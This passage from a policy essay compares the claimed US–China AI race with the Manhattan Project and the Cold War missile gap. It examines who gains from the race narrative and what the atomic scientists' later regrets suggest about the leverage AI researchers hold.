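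If the government moved AI development to a guarded site, as Aschenbrenner proposes, conditions would become much more like those of 1944, and the people best able to judge whether the race was real would need permission to discuss it.

### Who gains from the threat

Profit had little to do with the original fear of a German bomb. The scientists who raised the alarm were not selling anything, and DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, accepted a fee of one dollar on top of its costs.

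By the late 1950s, fear of the Soviet Union supported whole organizations. The Air Force made the highest forecasts of Soviet missiles and stood to operate most of the American missiles built in response. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, he warned of the "unwarranted influence" of what he called the military-industrial complex. An agency in that position can keep the fear going without lying, by preferring whichever of several uncertain estimates supports its budget.

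The most detailed account of such interests in AI is *When the Chips Are Down*, a study that Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim completed in April 2026. Liu's article for Transformer, largely based on the study, traces the claim of a race from 2017 onward through advertisements, lobbying papers, submissions to the government and testimony to Congress. She compares what people said about China with the contracts they won, the laws they opposed, the campaigns they paid for and the government jobs their associates held.

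| Who | What they said about China | What they sought or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta), 2018 | Limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones | Lighter regulation after a scandal over users' data |
| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | Larger Pentagon AI budgets; Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022 |
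| A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A California bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models |
| The American Edge Project, 2025 | A patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead | Fewer state AI laws |
| OpenAI, in comments on the AI Action Plan | China came up more than 30 times, in support of every proposal | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

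The article also reports larger sums. Palantir won defense contracts worth up to $10 billion, and the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essays. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, which he had said America must build. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, has raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI.

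There is convincing evidence that many people who promoted the race narrative also gained from it, but it is much harder to show that the narrative caused the policies. The Pentagon might have bought Palantir's software anyway. When California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill, he objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. Sacks offers some support for a causal link when she tells Liu that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." To test this impression from a well-placed observer, a researcher would need to compare similar proposals with and without the appeal to China.

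Other critics have reached similar conclusions. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. In a review of writing on the "AI cold war", Yujia He and Richard Heeks found critics arguing that the idea exaggerates Chinese capabilities, serves technology companies and defense contractors, and leads to self-reinforcing militarization. Their review shows that this criticism is common among scholars but does not measure how much influence the companies have.

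The narrative came from people worried about catastrophic risks from AI as well as from companies. Liu traces much of the Biden administration's thinking to these people and their institutions. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worked on such risks, funded two research groups that appear to have shaped the policy, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and RAND. Some of the officials behind the 2022 export controls came from the same circles. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Here, fear of the technology and fear of China supported the same policy, much as fear of fission and fear of Hitler did in 1939.

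### Money spent and careers made

In March 1945, three months after American investigators had found that Germany had no bomb, James Byrnes, who directed the wartime economy, wrote to President Roosevelt that spending on the Manhattan Project was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success. If the project failed, he warned, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism." He was worried about the political consequences at home, not about Germany. He suggested an outside review, but the easiest way to avoid the investigation he warned of was to finish the bomb.

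Commitment was one reason to continue after Germany's defeat, but there were others. Japan was still fighting, most of the money had been spent, and a working bomb might shorten the war. Japan's surrender removed the wartime reason too, yet the laboratories and plants kept operating, and within a few years the Soviet Union had become their main justification. The Soviet threat was real by then, partly because of the bomb itself, so the later history does not show that the plants would have kept running without an enemy.

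American officials have kept describing AI as a race with China even as their goal has changed. Under Biden, Liu reports, the goal was to keep China from reaching AGI first, so the government restricted sales of advanced chips. Several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is near, which one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." They still speak of a race, but David Sacks defined winning it as a future in which "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." In that view, selling chips abroad helps America win.

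A desire to defend past decisions cannot explain this, because Trump's team had not made Biden's policy. A simpler explanation is that "race" had become a useful word for whatever an administration already wanted to do. There is better evidence of personal commitment among lower-ranking officials. A 2021 commission on AI and national security, chaired by Eric Schmidt, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, and some of the people who later carried out the controls had worked for it. Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials involved in the controls, was defending them before the Senate for Anthropic by 2025. He may simply still find the argument convincing. Even so, people who have built their careers on a policy are poorly placed to notice first when the reason for it no longer holds.

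### Sincere belief and inconsistent policy

Many people who speak of a race sincerely believe in it. Liu accepts that some are true believers with legitimate concerns. Palladium distinguishes companies that sell products for geopolitical conflict, and their investors, from the heads of AI laboratories such as Amodei and Altman. It finds a deep conviction in the laboratory heads' early writings that AI is a winner-take-all contest and that the main danger is an adversary winning it. The scientists who urged on the Manhattan Project were also sincere, but they were wrong about Germany. Because so many believe in the race sincerely, exposing financial motives will not change many minds.

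People who profit from a warning can still be right. On 21 January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Trump that America "must win the AI war" and warning of China's surging abilities. His company sold AI services to the Pentagon, which was a good reason to check his claim about Chinese ability, but the claim holds up. DeepSeek had released its R1 model the day before, and Chinese models have since stayed within months of the American leaders. Wang's opponents have interests too. Nvidia, which calls export controls "misguided", would make money by selling chips to China.

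Under Trump, Washington licensed sales of advanced processors to China, which is evidence against a simple version of the critics' story, in which fear of losing a decisive race governs American policy. Phenomenal World attributes the turn toward exports partly to American technology companies, which had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and wanted customers abroad. Commercial interests promoted the race narrative when it brought contracts but resisted export controls, its most obvious consequence, when these reduced their sales. The narrative therefore seems to affect officials' statements more reliably than their actions.

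### Rivalry among American companies

The fiercest AI race may be between companies inside the United States. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed in 2017 that industry research groups were competing for a few talented researchers. A few years later, some OpenAI researchers, alarmed by how fast the company was moving, left and founded Anthropic, which became one of its main competitors. In a pitch document that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic then applied the reasoning of an arms race to other companies, telling investors that those training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." Meta and a startup called Safe Superintelligence have since joined the companies openly trying to build superintelligence.

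Even if China were proven not to be racing to AGI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would still compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. The Manhattan Project had no comparable competition, because one government employed everyone who was trying to build an American bomb.

A mistaken belief about China could prolong the race among American companies, even though that belief did not start it. The US government could make all of these companies slow down or meet the same safety standard, so that none would lose ground to an American rival by being careful. The usual objection is that China would gain instead, and opponents of California's safety bill relied on it in 2024.

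## Scientists who urged a race and later regretted it

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield writes that Einstein and Ellsberg, who helped to start the American sprints of the 1940s and 1950s, both came to see their part as the greatest mistake of their lives. He warns that AI researchers who call for a sprint against China could come to feel the same way.

The scientists regretted different things. Some regretted acting on a false belief about the rival, which bears directly on races based on misperception. Others regretted that they kept working after they learned the truth, which suggests that correct information may not be enough to stop a sprint. Still others objected to how the government used the weapon. Someone who thinks the bombing of Hiroshima was wrong may still think the United States was right to build the bomb.

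### Einstein and the letter

Einstein signed the August 1939 letter to Roosevelt and wrote to him twice more in the spring of 1940 to urge action. He never worked on the bomb, because the army refused him a security clearance in July 1940.

Einstein's clearest statement of regret appeared in Newsweek in March 1947, in an article that called him the man who started it all. The statement now circulates in two versions. Time quotes him as saying that he "would never have lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail, while the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project* has "I would have done nothing." In both, he regrets acting on a false belief and does not suggest that warning the president about a real German bomb would have been wrong.

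Five years later the Japanese magazine Kaizo asked Einstein why he had helped to produce such a weapon. In *On My Participation In The Atom Bomb Project*, Einstein (1952) replied that he had performed "a single act", signing the letter. This account omits the letters of 1940. He had known how dangerous a bomb would be, but he had thought that the Germans might be working on one with a good chance of success, and he "did not see any other way out."

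Einstein's strongest statement of regret comes from November 1954, when the chemist and peace campaigner Linus Pauling visited him in Princeton. According to Madan's *Einstein's mistake*, Pauling made a note outside the house afterwards and later copied it into his diary. The note quotes Einstein as saying, "I made one great mistake in my life," meaning his signature on the letter. He added that there was "some justification" in the danger that the Germans would make atomic bombs. Popular Science's *Einstein’s letter to Japan about atomic bomb fails to sell at auction* attributes the words to Einstein's own diary, but they come from Pauling's.

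Pauling made the remark public in May 1955, less than a month after Einstein died, so nobody could ask Einstein to confirm it. Pauling also had a cause to promote. But he wrote the words down at once and kept the part that excused the letter, which he would probably have left out if he had invented the confession.

The three statements are consistent if Einstein thought he had decided reasonably in 1939 but still wished he had decided differently. Another famous line, in which he says he should have become a watchmaker, doesn't help in judging his views, because Today in Science History's *Albert Einstein Quotes* lists it as a misquotation.

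### Szilárd and the petition

Szilárd feared the bomb before anyone had begun to build one. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an official biography, quotes him as writing, immediately after he heard about fission, that it might lead to energy and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs." When Fermi's reactor first ran in December 1942, Szilárd shook his hand and said the day would go down as a black one in human history. He kept working on the project because he feared a German bomb more than an American one.

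By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered, and he was trying to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan. He wrote two versions of a petition to President Harry Truman:

- The version of 3 July, which survives as *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. It collected 59 signatures at the project's Chicago laboratory, but Szilárd did not submit it.
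- The version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), was milder, because he wanted more support. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, Truman was to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilárd and 69 others signed it.

The final version of the petition begins with the signers' reason for working on the bomb. Until recently, they wrote, they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, against which the only defense might be "a counterattack by the same means." With Germany's defeat, "this danger is averted." The signers therefore treated their original fear as a good reason for the work. They also dated the end of the danger to Germany's defeat, although the Alsos mission had found months earlier that there was no German bomb.

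The signers also thought that being ahead gave the United States an "obligation of restraint." They warned that a nation that used the bomb first might open an era of devastation, and that if rival powers had such weapons without any control, cities everywhere would be in danger of sudden annihilation.

In a recording in UC San Diego Library's *Special event commemorating the life and work of physicist Leo Szilard* (1985), Szilárd explains that he knew he could not dissuade the government, but thought the time had come for scientists to go on record against bombing cities. In a cover letter of 4 July 1945 to colleagues at other laboratories, he pointed out that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and argued that the project's scientists would have much less excuse if they stayed silent.

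Neither Truman nor Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Two lists in the same archive file as the petition sort many of the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that project officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers, though the lists do not give their purpose.

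Szilárd does not say in any of these statements that it was wrong to start the project. He came closest in a 1949 short story, "My Trial as a War Criminal", in which the Soviet Union defeats the United States and he has to answer for his part in the bomb. The story shows that he had thought about how others might judge him, but it is fiction and not a confession. The regret he expressed was about the use of the bomb.

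### Why Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat realized in February 1939, while still in Poland, that fission might make a bomb possible. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to forget the idea because he did not think scientists should make such weapons. Germany's conquest of Poland that September changed his mind, and by the end of the year he was doing experiments in Liverpool. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one.

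Rotblat (1985) calls this reasoning a folly in *Leaving the bomb project*. He argues that if Hitler had had the bomb, his last order from the bunker in Berlin might well have been to destroy London, whatever retaliation Germany faced.

Rotblat began to doubt the German threat as soon as he reached Los Alamos in early 1944. The Americans were still far from a bomb despite an enormous effort and an industry untouched by the war, so he reasoned that Germany could hardly be about to finish one. He stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. Groves resisted good news about Germany for the same reason.

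That March, Groves came to dinner at the home of James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos. Rotblat remembered Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany. But he did not leave for another nine months, so the remark cannot have been his main reason. Late in the year, Chadwick told him about an intelligence report that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and a few days later Rotblat asked to leave.

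The security staff then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, though he had Chadwick's permission. He could disprove the rest from the dates in the file. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box with all his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he never got it back.

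Rotblat did not publish this account until 1985, and he warned readers that he had left out personal matters of some importance. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that Rotblat was partly pushed out. French scientists on the project wanted to go home and see Joliot-Curie, who was a Communist, and this caused a dispute between Washington and London. Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing non-British members from his team, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship.

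The dispute arose in December 1944, the month Rotblat left, so the timing fits both explanations. Both could be true, since Chadwick may have been glad to lose a man who wanted to go. Rotblat's later career still lends support to his own account. He gave up his old field for medical physics and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, although Brown notes that for some years he taught nuclear physics to people who would work on Britain's atomic program.

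### Why the others stayed

Rotblat could not discuss his decision to leave with his colleagues at the time, but he had talked with them about the bomb before, and he later asked why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work after years of calculation. These scientists meant to join the debate about its use after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped once the German threat was gone, but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers.

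Rotblat thought these scientists, the ones with a social conscience, were a minority. In his view, most of the others were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used. This was his impression forty years later, and he wasn't at Los Alamos in the last months before the test. But CERN Courier also reports that few people there questioned whether to continue, even though Germany was close to defeat and it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

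Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, said in a 1981 BBC interview that he had joined the bomb project because of the danger of a German bomb. He came to regret that, when Germany was defeated, it never occurred to him to reconsider why he was doing the work. He called that failure immoral, but he did not think he had been wrong to join.

Feynman's account suggests a problem that better intelligence could not solve. He had stopped thinking about his reason for working on the bomb, whereas the scientists who feared for their careers knew that their reason no longer applied and carried on anyway.

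### Ellsberg and the missile gap

Ellsberg wrote an essay against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy in 1944. In 1958 he was working seventy-hour weeks at RAND because he believed in the missile gap. When a former teacher at Harvard accused him in 1959 of selling out for a high salary, he answered that he would gladly do the work without pay.

In *The Doomsday Machine: Confessions of a Nuclear War Planner*, Ellsberg writes that secret official information had given him seemingly good reason to believe in a desperate race. He concludes that the fear "was based on illusion." Like Einstein's, his regret is about a false belief. In Belfield's summary, Ellsberg calls his part the greatest mistake of his life, but the passages that *Are you really in a race?* quotes from the book do not go that far.

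The intelligence estimate of 1961 changed Ellsberg's view of Soviet aims as well as Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union's only chance to gain the power to disarm the United States was in the few years after its first successful missile test, and it had not taken that chance. For Ellsberg this "virtually demolished" the idea that Soviet leaders were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had.

Washington used the new information to put pressure on Moscow, though the truth about a rival can also help calm a race. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech to show Soviet leaders that the Americans knew there was no missile gap. Ellsberg had influenced the speech. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and Belfield writes that the Soviet side took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. He sees two Soviet nuclear tests as the immediate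 response, including the largest explosion ever, on 30 October. It is doubtful that the largest test was a response, because Khrushchev had announced it before the speech. Belfield may still be right that the speech made Kennedy look reckless to Soviet leaders and so contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

### People who had no regrets

Groves never changed his mind about the use of the bomb. In 1963, when newspapers reported on the newly opened files about the scientists' petitions, he still thought the decision had been right and Szilárd still thought it had been wrong, according to *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* in Papers Past. The German threat had also mattered less to Groves than to the scientists. If Rotblat remembered the dinner correctly, Groves had another enemy in mind more than a year before Germany surrendered, so proof that there was no German bomb would not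 have removed his reason for building an American one.

Edward Teller, who later became the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, declined to sign Szilárd's petition. He wrote to Szilárd in July 1945 that the best hope was to show people what the weapon could do, to convince them that another war would be fatal. He added that using it in combat might even be the best way to show them. On this view, the bomb was worth having whether or not Germany had tried to build one.

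Rotblat recalled that many colleagues had first wanted the bomb as a deterrent. By his account, as they learned how cruelly the Japanese army treated its prisoners, they came to think the United States might have to use the bomb to end the war quickly. They kept working on it as their purpose changed.

Even Rotblat wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose. Einstein similarly told the Japanese philosopher Seiei Shinohara that force was appropriate against an enemy determined to destroy him and his people.

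### What regret can prove

A decision can be right and still lead to regret. As in the earlier example of a cheap sprint, a government can be right to sprint even though it will probably discover that its rival was doing nothing. The scientists who urged it on may well then wish they had kept quiet, but their regret would be a normal result of a sensible precaution. Einstein's comment that there was some justification for the letter is consistent with this.

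The scientists' regret is also poor evidence of what would have happened if they had not urged a race. Einstein's letter had so little effect that the United States might have built the bomb at about the same time even if he had refused to sign it.

A few famous regrets do not show what most of the scientists felt. Szilárd's petition had 70 signatures, about 1% of the scientists who worked on the bomb, by the lower estimates of their number. Many of the others never had the chance to sign, so the figure does not measure how many agreed with him, but it does not suggest a general revolt either. Scientists who regretted their work also had more reason to write and speak about it for the rest of their lives.

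The better evidence is how scientists responded when they learned that Germany was not building a bomb. Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he left when that reason no longer applied. Almost nobody followed him. Someone who wants AI researchers to avoid the same mistake cannot rely on telling them the truth about China after a sprint has begun.

### Hinton and Bengio

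Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, are the AI researchers most often compared with the atomic scientists. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not. He used to answer questions about dangerous research by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it, but by then he had stopped.

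When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, he distinguished two kinds of regret: guilt over something a person knew was wrong at the time, and regret over something the person would do again in the same circumstances but that may turn out badly. He said he felt the second kind, because he worried that systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control. Einstein could have described his regret over his letter the same way.

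Bengio told the BBC in May 2023 that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realized how quickly AI would develop. Two months earlier he had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading companies did not.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio had urged his country to race another, so the comparison with Szilárd and Einstein is only partial. They also underestimated how quickly AI would advance, while the atomic scientists had overestimated Germany. Hinton had thought that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Correct information about China would not have changed anything he or Bengio did.

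Aschenbrenner resembles Szilárd more closely, because he has called for a national sprint and named China as the rival. It is too early to know whether he will have reason to regret it.

### What power AI researchers have

The physicists had the most influence before their governments understood what building a bomb would take. At that stage, a short memorandum could start the British program, and a discouraging estimate could help turn German officials against a bomb. By 1945 the US Army had the plants, the money and nearly finished bombs, and 70 scientists could not get a petition to the president. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* describes how, after Hiroshima, many of them formed groups that became the Federation of American Scientists and campaigned for international control of nuclear energy.

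Leading AI researchers have some of the same power. Companies compete hard for a small number of them, and officials depend on them to judge how soon AGI might arrive. They can also act together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned as chief executive within days. The employees wanted to keep Altman, not to slow the company's work, but the episode showed how much a company depends on its staff.

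Some of them run the companies, which gives them a power Szilárd never had. Amodei, who was a researcher before he led Anthropic, could delay the training of its next model without petitioning anyone.

The researchers' power also has limits. A researcher who leaves one company can easily strengthen another, as the founders of Anthropic did. A single government project would remove this problem but leave researchers with only one employer in the field. As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, companies will need their researchers less, so threatening to leave will give them less influence each year.

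Departing staff can still face a demand for silence like the one Rotblat obeyed for forty years. OpenAI used to ask people who left to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign. After the press reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

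Researchers who might join a national sprint would have the most influence before it began. Refusing outright would be risky if the rival really was sprinting, and a government could probably replace a few people who refused. A group of scarce experts could instead agree to join on conditions. They could ask to see the intelligence about the rival, including the views of analysts who disagreed, and for a fresh review every few months by people outside the project. They could also insist on the right to tell colleagues their reasons if they left.

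A government might reject these terms, since its intelligence about China would be among its most closely guarded secrets. Even then, researchers could write down their reason for joining and decide in advance what evidence would make them stop. Feynman had a clear reason for joining in 1943, but his work at Los Alamos never required him to check whether it was still true.
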